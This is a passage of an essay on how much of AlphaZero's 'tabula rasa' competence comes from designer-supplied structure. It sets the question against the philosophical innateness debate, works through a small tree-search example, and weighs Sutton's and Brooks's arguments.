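# How much of a "from scratch" learner's competence comes from its designers

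## Blank slates, built-in structure and inductive bias

A tabula rasa learner is a system that supposedly starts as a blank slate and gets its competence from experience. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It began with random weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and saw no human games, though its designers' paper lists several things they gave it, including the rules. Its success therefore has at least two possible sources: what the program learned, and designer-supplied structure, meaning whatever people fix before learning starts. Philosophers have debated a similar question about the human mind since Plato, and much of the vocabulary for discussing machines comes from that debate.

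### White paper and veined marble

Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), asked his readers to suppose that the mind begins as "white paper, void of all characters". He argued that its ideas come from experience, through either sensation or reflection. Through sensation, the mind gets ideas from outside things, such as yellow, cold and hard. Through reflection, it notices its own operations and so gets ideas such as doubting, reasoning and willing.

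Reflection, as Locke describes it, already requires a mind with some built-in abilities. He wrote that the mind's operations proceed "from powers intrinsical and proper to itself". Gross and Rey's handbook chapter *Innateness* lists the operations by which he thought people build complex ideas out of simple ones: compounding, comparing and abstracting. Experience supplies the material for these operations, but Locke, who was arguing against innate ideas and principles, never claimed that it supplies the ability to carry them out.

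His case against innate ideas rested partly on simplicity. *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that both sides agree that people learn from experience, and only one side adds innate ideas. If experience alone can explain what people know, the addition is unnecessary. The argument depends on that condition, and someone still has to provide the explanation.

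Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that nobody could learn the truths of arithmetic from the senses alone. His *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke from about 1704 that Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2005, begins by observing that the senses give us only particular instances. The Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn into night within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to treat this as a universal rule, because it fails near the North Pole. Yet people know that the truths of arithmetic hold without exception, so Leibniz concluded that the proof of these truths must draw on something inside the mind.

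Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins mark out the shape of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to bring the figure out, but the block is more inclined to take that shape than any other. On this view, innate ideas are "inclinations, dispositions, tendencies", and a newborn need not be thinking any of them. Leibniz added that "there are no completely uniform pages", and suspected that Locke basically agreed with him. Gross and Rey note that most present-day writers have dropped the link between innate ideas and knowledge that needs no evidence, since an inborn belief could be false. The marble comparison is still useful, though, because a learner can start out inclined towards some results without containing any of them.

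### Chomsky's argument from what children do not hear

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky revived the Leibnizian side with an argument about grammar. Consider how English turns a statement into a question. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears many such pairs could settle on either of two rules:

- move the first "is" to the front;
- move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

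Both rules fit every short sentence, but they give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Chomsky held that children hear too few sentences like this to work out which rule is correct, yet they still learn the correct one. He concluded that something in the child must favour rules that refer to the structure of a sentence over rules that count words from the left. He called this inborn constraint on the form of human languages universal grammar. This kind of reasoning is known as the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

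In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain distinguishes a version of the poverty of the stimulus argument that is based on the lack of corrections. Parents rarely tell children that a sentence is ungrammatical, so a child who adopted too permissive a rule would keep hearing sentences that fit it and would have little reason to give it up.

A common objection is that all learning goes beyond the evidence. Someone who has eaten a few curries can recognise a new one, and nobody proposes an inborn faculty for recognising curry. The philosophers Margolis and Laurence reply in *In Defense of Nativism* (2013) that this misreads the argument, which is about whether the learner goes beyond the evidence in a way that general-purpose learning could not reproduce. This seems right, and it means the argument depends on how good general-purpose learning can get.

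Their own examples vary in force. Squirrels raised alone, with no solid objects to handle, will dig, bury and pat down the first nuts they receive, even on a bare floor where no hole can form. They had no experience from which a general-purpose learner could have acquired this behaviour, so it must be largely built in. The linguistic example concerns English-speaking children who pass through a phase of asking things like "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" They do not copy this from adults, and they put the extra word only in certain positions, a pattern that German allows. This is suggestive, but researchers would need to train a general-purpose learner on the same English to see whether it makes the same mistakes. Cain also reports replies from researchers who find that children's input is richer than Chomsky supposed, and from others who find that children get indirect evidence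 of their errors. Researchers can now test parts of the dispute with neural networks.

### Where the two sides part

Nobody in this debate defends a literal blank slate. As Margolis and Laurence put it, something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks do not, and both sides agree that it is innate. Margolis and Laurence quote the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

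Empiricists and nativists disagree about what kind of machinery a learner starts with. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) use the term "acquisition base" for all the psychological structures that a learner has not learned and on which its later learning rests. Empiricists hold that competence comes mainly from experience, through a few general learning mechanisms. Nativists, whom Margolis and Laurence also call rationalists, hold that much of it rests on rich, partly domain-specific built-in structure. These views are ends of a continuum, and a person can be a nativist about language and an empiricist about cookery.

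A domain here means a subject matter. A domain-specific mechanism, such as a device for recognising faces, is useful for only one kind of problem. A domain-general mechanism, such as the ability to notice which things tend to occur together, is useful for many kinds.

Nativists accept that people learn. A nativist about faces, for example, thinks that people learn each new face using a system specialised for the job. So evidence that a system learned something does not count against nativism about that thing.

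A domain-specific ability need not be innate. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, treat chess expertise as domain-specific even though it takes long practice to acquire. If researchers found components devoted to king safety in a trained chess network, that alone would not support nativism. The components, or something equally chess-specific that they developed from, would have to be present before training.

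In an AI system, the closest equivalent to an acquisition base is the structure its designers supplied. But some of that structure, such as a program that enforces the rules of a game, would count as part of the environment if the learner were a child.

### Several rules for the same data

Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to predict the next one. If each number doubles the last, the answer is 16. If the gaps grow by two each time (2, then 4, then 6), the answer is 14. If the list repeats in blocks of three, the answer is 2. Any other number could also come next, because some polynomial of degree three or less gives 2, 4, 8 and then that number. All these rules fit the data perfectly, so the data can't determine which one the learner should choose. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well.

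The child choosing between two rules for questions is in the same position, and so is anyone who has seen only green emeralds. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue if examined after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People expect emeralds examined after that date to be green, but that expectation does not come only from the emeralds they have seen, which fit both descriptions.

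Biases can be hard or soft. A learner with a hard bias that can represent only quadratic formulas must answer 14, because exactly one quadratic passes through the three points. If the next number turns out to be 16, none of its formulas fit. A learner with a soft bias can represent all the candidates but ranks some above others, so it can start with 14 and switch to doubling when it sees the 16. A hard bias reduces the data a learner needs if the bias is right, but the learner can recover more easily from a wrong bias if it is soft.

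### No Free Lunch

A learner cannot do without bias. Wolpert (1996) supports this with a No Free Lunch theorem in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, which compares algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set. Loosely stated, for any two algorithms A and B, there are as many possible target functions on which A does better as there are on which B does better. For yes/no problems, this means that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs across all possible problems.

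For example, suppose a learner has to identify a function that takes the answers to three yes/no questions and returns yes or no. There are eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. The learner sees the correct output for six of the inputs, and each output matches the answer to the first question. The two unseen inputs are (no, yes, yes) and (yes, yes, yes). Only four of the 256 functions agree with everything the learner has seen, one for each way of assigning outputs to those two inputs.

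A pattern-follower assumes that the output keeps matching the first answer, so it predicts "no" and then "yes", while a contrarian predicts "yes" and then "no".

| True outputs for the two unseen inputs | Pattern-follower: number right | Contrarian: number right |
|---|---|---|
| no, yes | 2 | 0 |
| no, no | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

A learner that always predicts "yes" also averages one out of two, and so does one that flips a coin. Each unseen input is a "yes" in two of the four completions and a "no" in the other two, so no way of guessing can average better. This holds whatever the six observed outputs were. Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that best predicts held-out data. On average, it does no better than choosing the method that predicts held-out data worst.

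The exact tie depends on how one scores errors. Wolpert showed that the tie breaks under quadratic loss, where the penalty grows with the square of the error. In the small case, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, a learner that always answers one-half would then beat both learners in the table by hedging, without learning anything from the six observations.

So a learner beats chance on new cases because its bias matches the problems it meets. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this doesn't mean each kind of problem needs its own tailored learner, because the theorem averages over all functions equally, while real problems are not spread evenly over them. Many writers have drawn that conclusion, which would easily settle the question in the nativist's favour.

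Their measure of pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. A typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Almost all possible functions are therefore patternless, and an even average over all functions mostly reflects cases where no learner could learn anything. Real datasets compress well. Cases like the first row of the table are therefore more common in the world than cases like the last, and one general bias towards simplicity can help in many domains.

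Goldblum and colleagues support this with experiments. They took tables of data, such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks, a design meant for photographs, to predict the labels. The networks did well even though the images had no spatial pattern. They also gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, and found that the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer. Because GPT-3 might have learned this from its training text, they then generated binary sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier language model, with random weights. Repetitive, low-complexity sequences still appeared far more often than expected by chance.

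This is a good answer to the claim that every domain needs a bespoke learner, but it does not show that a learner can be a blank slate. An untrained GPT-2 has seen no data, so its bias towards simple sequences must come from how people built and initialised it, and Goldblum and colleagues credit architecture with much of networks' ability to generalise. Simplicity is not a neutral standard either, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For example, whether 14 or 16 is the simpler continuation of 2, 4, 8 depends on whether doubling is one of the language's basic operations. The choice of language can decide the answer when there are only three numbers, though it matters little with a great deal of data.

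### What a designer can supply

Seven kinds of designer-supplied structure recur across AI systems, some far more domain-specific than others.

- Rules: a description or simulation of the task, from which the system can work out what each action leads to. These usually serve one task only.
- Input and output format: how people encode the situation for the learner, and what answers it can give. A chess position might go in as an eight-by-eight grid and a move come out.
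- Architecture: the fixed layout of a neural network, within which learning adjusts the weights. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors all over an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.
- Learning rule: the procedure that changes the weights in response to errors. The same one can often serve for games, pictures and text.
- Search: a procedure for looking ahead before acting. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, simulates many lines of play and keeps statistics on each move.
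- Reward function: the rule that scores outcomes, and so fixes what counts as success.
- Choice of data: which examples the learner gets, and how many. Self-play, in which a system trains on games against itself, does away with human games, but someone still decides how the system generates its own.

The length of a design's description is a poor guide to how much the design contributes. Goldblum and colleagues point out that 280 characters of code are enough to specify an image-recognition model close to the best of its time. They also calculate that if a designer used only 20,000 held-out examples to pick the best of 100 million candidate models, the chosen model's error on new data would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Designers work somewhat like this, trying many designs and keeping what scores well, so part of what they build into a learner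 is something they learned from data.

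## How AlphaZero learns and what its designers supplied

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, capturing stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's earlier Go programs began by imitating human players, and one of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and saw no human games. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, also beat AlphaGo Master, a program stronger than AlphaGo Lee that had first been trained on human games.

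### Two guesses and a search

The part of AlphaGo Zero that learns is a single neural network, (p, v) = f(s). The input s is a position. The output p is a guess about which move to play, given as 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a guess about who will win, given as a number between −1 and 1, where a value near 1 means that the player to move should expect to win. Both guesses are worthless while the network's weights are random.

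The program improves on these guesses with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move in training, it runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position once, and the program passes the resulting v back along the line. For every move a in every position s that it has reached, the search stores three numbers:

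- P(s, a), the probability that the network gave the move;
- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have tried it;
- Q(s, a), the average of the values that came back from those simulations.

At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U, where

U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The sum under the square root counts all visits so far to the moves available in s, and c_puct is a constant that the designers set. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so a move has to return good values for the search to keep picking it.

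After the last simulation, the program converts each move's visit count, N, into a new probability, π, proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is called the temperature. When τ is 1, a move with twice the visits gets twice the probability. When τ is close to 0, the most-visited move gets nearly all the probability.

### A small search worked by hand

Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its value estimates for the resulting positions are −0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the player who is choosing, and searching further ahead doesn't change them. The constant c_puct is 1, and Q is 0 for any move the search has not tried. On the first simulation all the bonuses are zero, so the moves tie, and we break the tie in favour of A because it has the highest probability.

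On the second simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.10, while B scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30, so the search tries B. Some of the later steps look like this:

| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B |

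After ten simulations the search has tried A twice, B eight times and C never. With τ at 1, π is therefore 0.2, 0.8 and 0. B is now four times as probable as A, although the network's first guess made A twice as probable as B. This correction came from the network's own values for the positions one move ahead, which were inconsistent with its first guess about the moves. Training then moves p towards π, so the next search can start from a better guess.

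The search improves the guess only if the values are good enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains. If A were the winning move, the search above would have made the guess worse. The search also needs enough simulations. With these figures, it would not try C until simulation 24, so if C were the winning move, stopping after ten would cut its probability from 0.1 to zero. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero is not guaranteed to improve its policy when it runs few simulations. AlphaGo Zero's designers ran 1,600 and mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move had some chance of being tried.

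### From finished games to new weights

The search can't produce good values from nothing, so the program also needs information from outside the network, which it gets from the results of finished games. AlphaGo Zero plays both sides, choosing moves according to π. It samples the first 30 moves of each game to vary the positions, then plays the most-visited move. The game ends when both sides pass, when the program resigns because one side's prospects are too poor, or after 722 moves. The program then labels every position with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

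Each position thus provides a training example (s, π, z). The learning rule adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner. If v were 0.1 in the example above and the player went on to win, this term would be (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second term is smallest when p matches π. It is about 1.07 for the network's original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would drop to about 0.50 if p equalled π. The last term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. Its constant c, which is unrelated to c_puct, is 0.0001.

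At the start of training v is noise, but z is the actual result of a game. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so the network can start to learn which kinds of position tend to lead to wins. Better values improve the search, and a better search provides better targets for p and stronger games to learn from. Silver and colleagues report that after three hours of training AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does.

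Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero at Facebook AI Research and found that their network learned good middle-game and endgame moves at nearly the same rate. One might expect the network to master endings first and work backwards, since the labels come from the ends of games.

### The designers' list for Go

Silver and colleagues published a list of the domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero. They included whatever someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game of the same general type. The list has four items:

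- Rules. The program has perfect knowledge of them. It uses them to generate the positions in its simulations and to score any simulated game that reaches an end, and it receives the set of legal moves in each position.
- Scoring. Self-play and search use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite score even if the players stop before settling their borders. Human scoring rules don't, though the designers used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games.
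- Board shape. The input is a 19×19 image, so the network's layout matches the grid.
- Symmetry. A Go position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection. The designers used this to turn each training position into eight, and to rotate or reflect positions at random during search. They also showed the network every position from the point of view of the player to move, since swapping the colours changes nothing except komi, the points White gets for going second.

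The rules are probably the most valuable thing the designers supplied, because AlphaZero uses them in its search as well as in the actual game. In the game they act as a referee, and a human player gets the same help from the board and the opponent. In the search they act as a simulator that can play out any line of moves without error, which human beginners who have just read the rules can't do in their heads. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, had to learn a substitute for the simulator.

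The third item includes both the shape of the board and the information a player needs, which the designers had to work out and encoded as 17 layers of zeros and ones. Sixteen layers show each side's stones in the last eight positions, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position and a player can't tell from the current stones alone whether a move would do so. The last layer gives the colour to play, which matters because of komi.

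AlphaGo Zero's designers left out the hand-made patterns that earlier Go programs relied on. They also left out a rule, used in all of those programs, against filling in one's own "eyes", the surrounded empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero could make any legal move, so it had to learn for itself that filling in its own eyes is usually a terrible idea.

### The move to chess and shogi

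Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, training separate copies for chess, shogi and Go. They list five things they supplied. The first two are the grid-shaped format, which now applies to moves as well as positions, and perfect knowledge of the rules. Third, they used the rules to decide what the input and output should contain, such as castling rights or the ways pieces move. Fourth, they scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Fifth, they set a maximum game length based on typical games. Chess and shogi games that ran past it counted as draws, and Go games were scored by Tromp-Taylor rules.

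The third item contains a lot of information about chess. The network's output is a stack of 73 eight-by-eight grids. The square identifies the piece to pick up, and the grid identifies how to move it. Fifty-six grids cover straight and diagonal moves (seven distances in eight directions), eight cover knight moves, and nine cover promotions to a piece other than a queen. So even before training, the network has a separate output for each kind of move a knight can make. The designers also tried a plain list of moves without this layout. Training was slightly slower, but the final results were almost identical.

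They removed or loosened several other parts of AlphaGo Zero:

| Part | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | Used in training and search | Not used, even for Go |
| Outcome | Win or loss | Win, draw or loss |
| Network that generates self-play games | Best so far; a new one had to win over 55% of 400 test games | The latest one |
| Search settings | Tuned for Go | Copied from AlphaGo Zero for all three games, apart from the noise |

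A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the final version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, which reported that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. They concluded that a general method could match the performance of one that exploited the board's symmetry. The result shows that exploiting symmetry was unnecessary, but not how much it helped, because the two systems also differed in other ways. In the 2017 version of the paper, AlphaZero won 60 games out of 100 after generating 21 million games of self-play, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, and training on batches twice as large.

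AlphaZero's designers used a convolutional network for all three games, though its use of the same local detectors across the board suits Go best. In Go, a stone's safety depends on the points next to it in the same way almost anywhere on the board. In chess, a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still reached a superhuman level in chess and shogi despite the poorer fit.

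### What the lists leave out

The designers' test for their first list picks out knowledge that differs from one board game to another. It excludes anything that helps with all such games, and the lists omit at least five supplied parts wholly or partly for this reason.

Tree search is the largest part of what the designers supplied. They programmed AlphaZero to look ahead, to assume that the opponent will also choose good moves, and to spend more time on promising lines. It learned none of this in training. The procedure is general in that the same code works for chess and Go, but Silver and colleagues note that researchers first introduced Monte Carlo tree search for Go. They also describe their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and neither player has hidden information. All three of AlphaZero's games are of this kind.

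The network uses residual convolutional layers, a design from image recognition. Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The list includes the network's match to the grid, but not the years of work on photographs that had gone into the design. In the designers' own comparison, replacing AlphaGo Lee's older convolutional layers with residual ones added more than 600 Elo points.

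The designers chose the search settings, such as c_puct, by automated tuning on earlier networks. For the three-day run, they used the settings that gave the best self-play results with a network from a preliminary run. For the 40-day run, they tuned the settings again with the network from the three-day run. Each run therefore started with random weights, but with search settings tuned on a network already trained on Go.

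The practice went back to the first AlphaGo programs. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind fitted a statistical model to the results of past settings and used it to choose which settings to try next, playing 50 games with each candidate. In two rounds before the Lee Sedol match, tuning the search raised a version's win rate against its untuned self to 63.2% and 64.4%, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. The best values differed greatly from those people had found by hand, and the team passed them on to the developers of the next version.

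This tuning also influenced AlphaGo Zero's design. The early programs judged positions partly with a network and partly with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. As the versions improved, the tuning gave more and more weight to the network, and Chen and colleagues say that this eventually led the team to abandon rollouts. AlphaGo Zero saw no human games, but its designers had learned what to leave out of it partly from these earlier programs, which had been trained on human games. I would not call this influence human data in any ordinary sense, and its effect on AlphaGo Zero's play is hard to estimate.

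The designers also chose the reward: the rules of Go determine who wins, but scoring every game as +1 or −1 was the designers' decision. A win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty, so training did not favor larger margins. NeuroGo, an earlier self-play program, learned to predict territory instead. The rules are compatible with either target, and AlphaGo Zero could not have learned from its games which one to pursue.

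Finally, AlphaZero's designers supplied a large amount of computing power, including 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate its games. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, over ten times as many as any earlier model. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that training compute has grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

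Computing power lets a program gain more experience, but it is not an inductive bias because it does not favour one move over another. Someone who played ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. If those games averaged 200 moves, the program ran about 1.6 trillion simulations while playing them.

### What "tabula rasa" meant to the designers

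In the abstract of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues described their method as working "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules". In DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the system starts with a neural network that "knows nothing about the game of Go" and plays by combining this network with "a powerful search algorithm". On this description, the network's weights start out blank, but the search is there from the beginning.

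The 2018 paper on AlphaZero makes the most careful version of the "tabula rasa" claim. Silver and colleagues dropped the term from the abstract and defined it in the text as "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". Their evidence was that the same algorithm had succeeded in several domains. This claim restricts the kind of structure the program starts with but still allows a great deal of it. In the terms of the older debate, they claimed that AlphaZero's starting equipment is domain-general, as an empiricist would say of a child's.

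Success in three games is decent evidence for that claim, but all three are two-player grid games with full information and exact rules that a computer can simulate. A component could work in all three and still be useless outside this family. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a component isn't specific to Go than that it isn't specific to board games.

The designers' papers describe nearly all of this, including the rules, encodings, layers, loss, tuning and number of simulations, in enough detail for others to rebuild the system. Tian and colleagues did so, and an early version of their program won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. DeepMind had not released its code or trained models, or stated the value of c_puct, for which Tian's team chose 1.5. The team could not work out the total cost because DeepMind had not said how many machines generated AlphaGo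 Zero's games. Early in training, their network overrated White's chances, which made Black resign too soon, so they added their own correction by training on equal numbers of wins for each colour.

These gaps are small compared with what the papers disclose, and none of them hides any substantial Go strategy. The designers' methods sections contain almost all the evidence needed to argue either that AlphaZero was far from blank or that it learned nearly everything that matters. People who hold these two views disagree about how much of the program's skill to credit to its simulator, search procedure and network layout, which contain no advice about how to play well.

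## The empiricist case: general learning did the work

AlphaZero learned to play well without any instruction in strategy. An empiricist takes its success as evidence that a few general learning mechanisms, given enough experience, can produce expert skill. The same algorithm mastered three games, so it can't have depended on anything peculiar to Go. DeepMind's programs also got stronger after their designers removed the human games and the handcrafted Go features, which is hard to reconcile with the view that this knowledge accounted for most of their skill.

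AlphaGo Zero also learned a lot about Go that nobody had built into it. Silver and colleagues report that it rediscovered standard human corner sequences and eventually favored previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. This difference is mild evidence that its designers had not passed on a human way of understanding the game.

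Earlier self-play programs started with more Go knowledge than AlphaGo Zero and played much worse. NeuroGo's designers built ideas such as connectivity, territory and eyes into its network, but it reached only a weak amateur level. NeuroGo also ran on far weaker computers, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Two comparisons with human data

AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It shared AlphaGo Zero's network architecture, reinforcement learning algorithm and search algorithm. But its designers first trained it on human games and gave it AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts.

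In a tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero earned an Elo rating of 5,185 and Master earned 4,858. That 327-point lead predicts about 87 wins in 100 games. When the two programs played a 100-game match with much longer time limits, AlphaGo Zero won 89–11.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict expert moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It chose the expert's move 60.4% of the time on test games, more often than any earlier published system. It also predicted the moves and winners of human professional games better than the self-taught network did. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to train.

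These results are good evidence that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human examples. They also make it plausible that human examples can limit a program, since a network that copied experts perfectly would, without search, choose moves only as well as they do.

The match against Master is a poor test of that second idea. The AlphaGo Zero that played it had 40 residual blocks and had trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. The designers' description of Master omits its network size and training time, so AlphaGo Zero may have won partly because it was bigger or had trained for longer. The two programs also differed in their features and in their use of human games and rollouts, so dropping the rollouts could have helped even if the human games did no harm. To find out what the human games did, someone would have to train two otherwise identical programs for the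 same length of time, one starting from human games and one from random weights.

The human-trained network is a closer match because it had the same architecture, but its training targets were different. In each position, it learned to predict the single move the human had played, while AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the probabilities its search produced. The designers also cut the human-trained network's weight on predicting the winner to one hundredth, because networks trained on human games had tended to overfit the results, whereas AlphaGo Zero could keep generating new games.

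The experiment compares training on human experts' moves with training on moves chosen by a search program, and the search program's moves produced the better player. An empiricist can accept this, because the search is general enough to work in chess and shogi too. But the designers wrote the search, and removing the human games made AlphaGo Zero more dependent on it and on the simulator the search uses.

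### Sutton's bitter lesson

One family of game-playing programs can't establish that general methods usually win. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning who counts Silver among his former students, made the broader case. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew on 70 years of AI research to argue roughly as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so researchers soon have far more of it than they had when they began a project.
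2. Search and learning keep getting better as computation grows.
3. Building in human knowledge of a domain helps at first, but the gains level off, and the knowledge can get in the way of search and learning.
4. So in the long run, programs built around search and learning beat programs built around human knowledge.

The third premise is the contentious one. Sutton defends it partly by arguing that researchers who spend time on human knowledge have less time for general methods and get attached to their approach. He also thinks such knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. He adds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should stop trying to build in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He thinks they should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

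His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. The account of game programs in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, supports the first premise. Researchers widely thought that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, until faster graphics chips made it possible in 2013 to train a simple network to play Atari video games from the pixels.

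This is a respectable historical pattern, but Sutton chose cases in which general methods had won, and a short essay leaves little room to look for cases where they lost. The chess example also gives an empiricist limited support. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search that its designers wrote, and Sutton says learning did not play a big role in it.

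Sutton's vision example doesn't fit well with his advice. He says that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. But a network that treats an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture has a symmetry built in, and symmetries are on his list of things to leave out. AlphaZero fits the essay better, since its designers stopped using the rotations and reflections of the Go board and still got a stronger program. But the match with Master is too loose a comparison to establish the third premise, that human knowledge eventually holds programs back.

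Sutton was also mainly giving advice about research. A researcher could follow it by building only general methods and still think the system owed much of its skill to how well people had designed those methods.

### Brooks on where the design went

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that researchers had moved human design to other parts of the system rather than eliminating it.

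Brooks's first example is convolution. He thinks it would take many orders of magnitude more computation for a network to learn for itself that an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

Another example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, since they expect red on a stop sign and white on a speed limit sign. The network had no built-in way of working out an object's real colour from the pixels in different lighting, and it had not learned one from tens of millions of training images. Designers could add a component for this, or collect and label a much larger set of images. Brooks says the labelling would be "just as much building knowledge in". People also have to choose a suitable architecture and training regime for most problems, and engineers have begun to design special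 chips for particular networks.

AlphaGo Zero's designers found some support for this when they trained four networks on the same self-play games, varying only the architecture. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, added around another 600. Together, these gains are almost four times AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master, though the ratio is rough because the ratings come from different sets of players. Human design choices clearly made a large difference even when the data stayed the same.

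Brooks is right that a fair account has to include all this work. He is less convincing when he treats it as equivalent to building in knowledge. A component for judging colour helps only with vision, whereas residual layers came from image recognition and then worked in Go, chess and shogi, so they can't contain much that is specific to any of those tasks. Labels carry human knowledge of the task, but AlphaZero had no human labels. Brooks's reply shows that people did a great deal of designing, but the nativist case also requires that what they built in was rich and partly specific to the domain.

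### Empiricism with some machinery

Empiricists in AI had already accepted that learners need some structure. In October 2017, two weeks before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, Yann LeCun debated the psychologist Gary Marcus at New York University on whether AI needs more innate machinery. LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who then led Facebook's AI research, agreed that AI needs some. He wanted to build in as little as possible and have machines learn most of what they know about the world by observing it. This is a sensible research policy, though it leaves open how much innate machinery AI needs.

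The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, is more concerned with what kind of structure a learner has than with how much. He objects to a formula that Marcus proposed in a critique of AlphaZero:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

In Marcus's account, an empiricist holds that a mind starts with no innate knowledge and no formats for representing things, that its algorithms amount to something like a rule for adjusting weights, and that everything else comes from experience. Buckner replies that influential empiricists never held this view.

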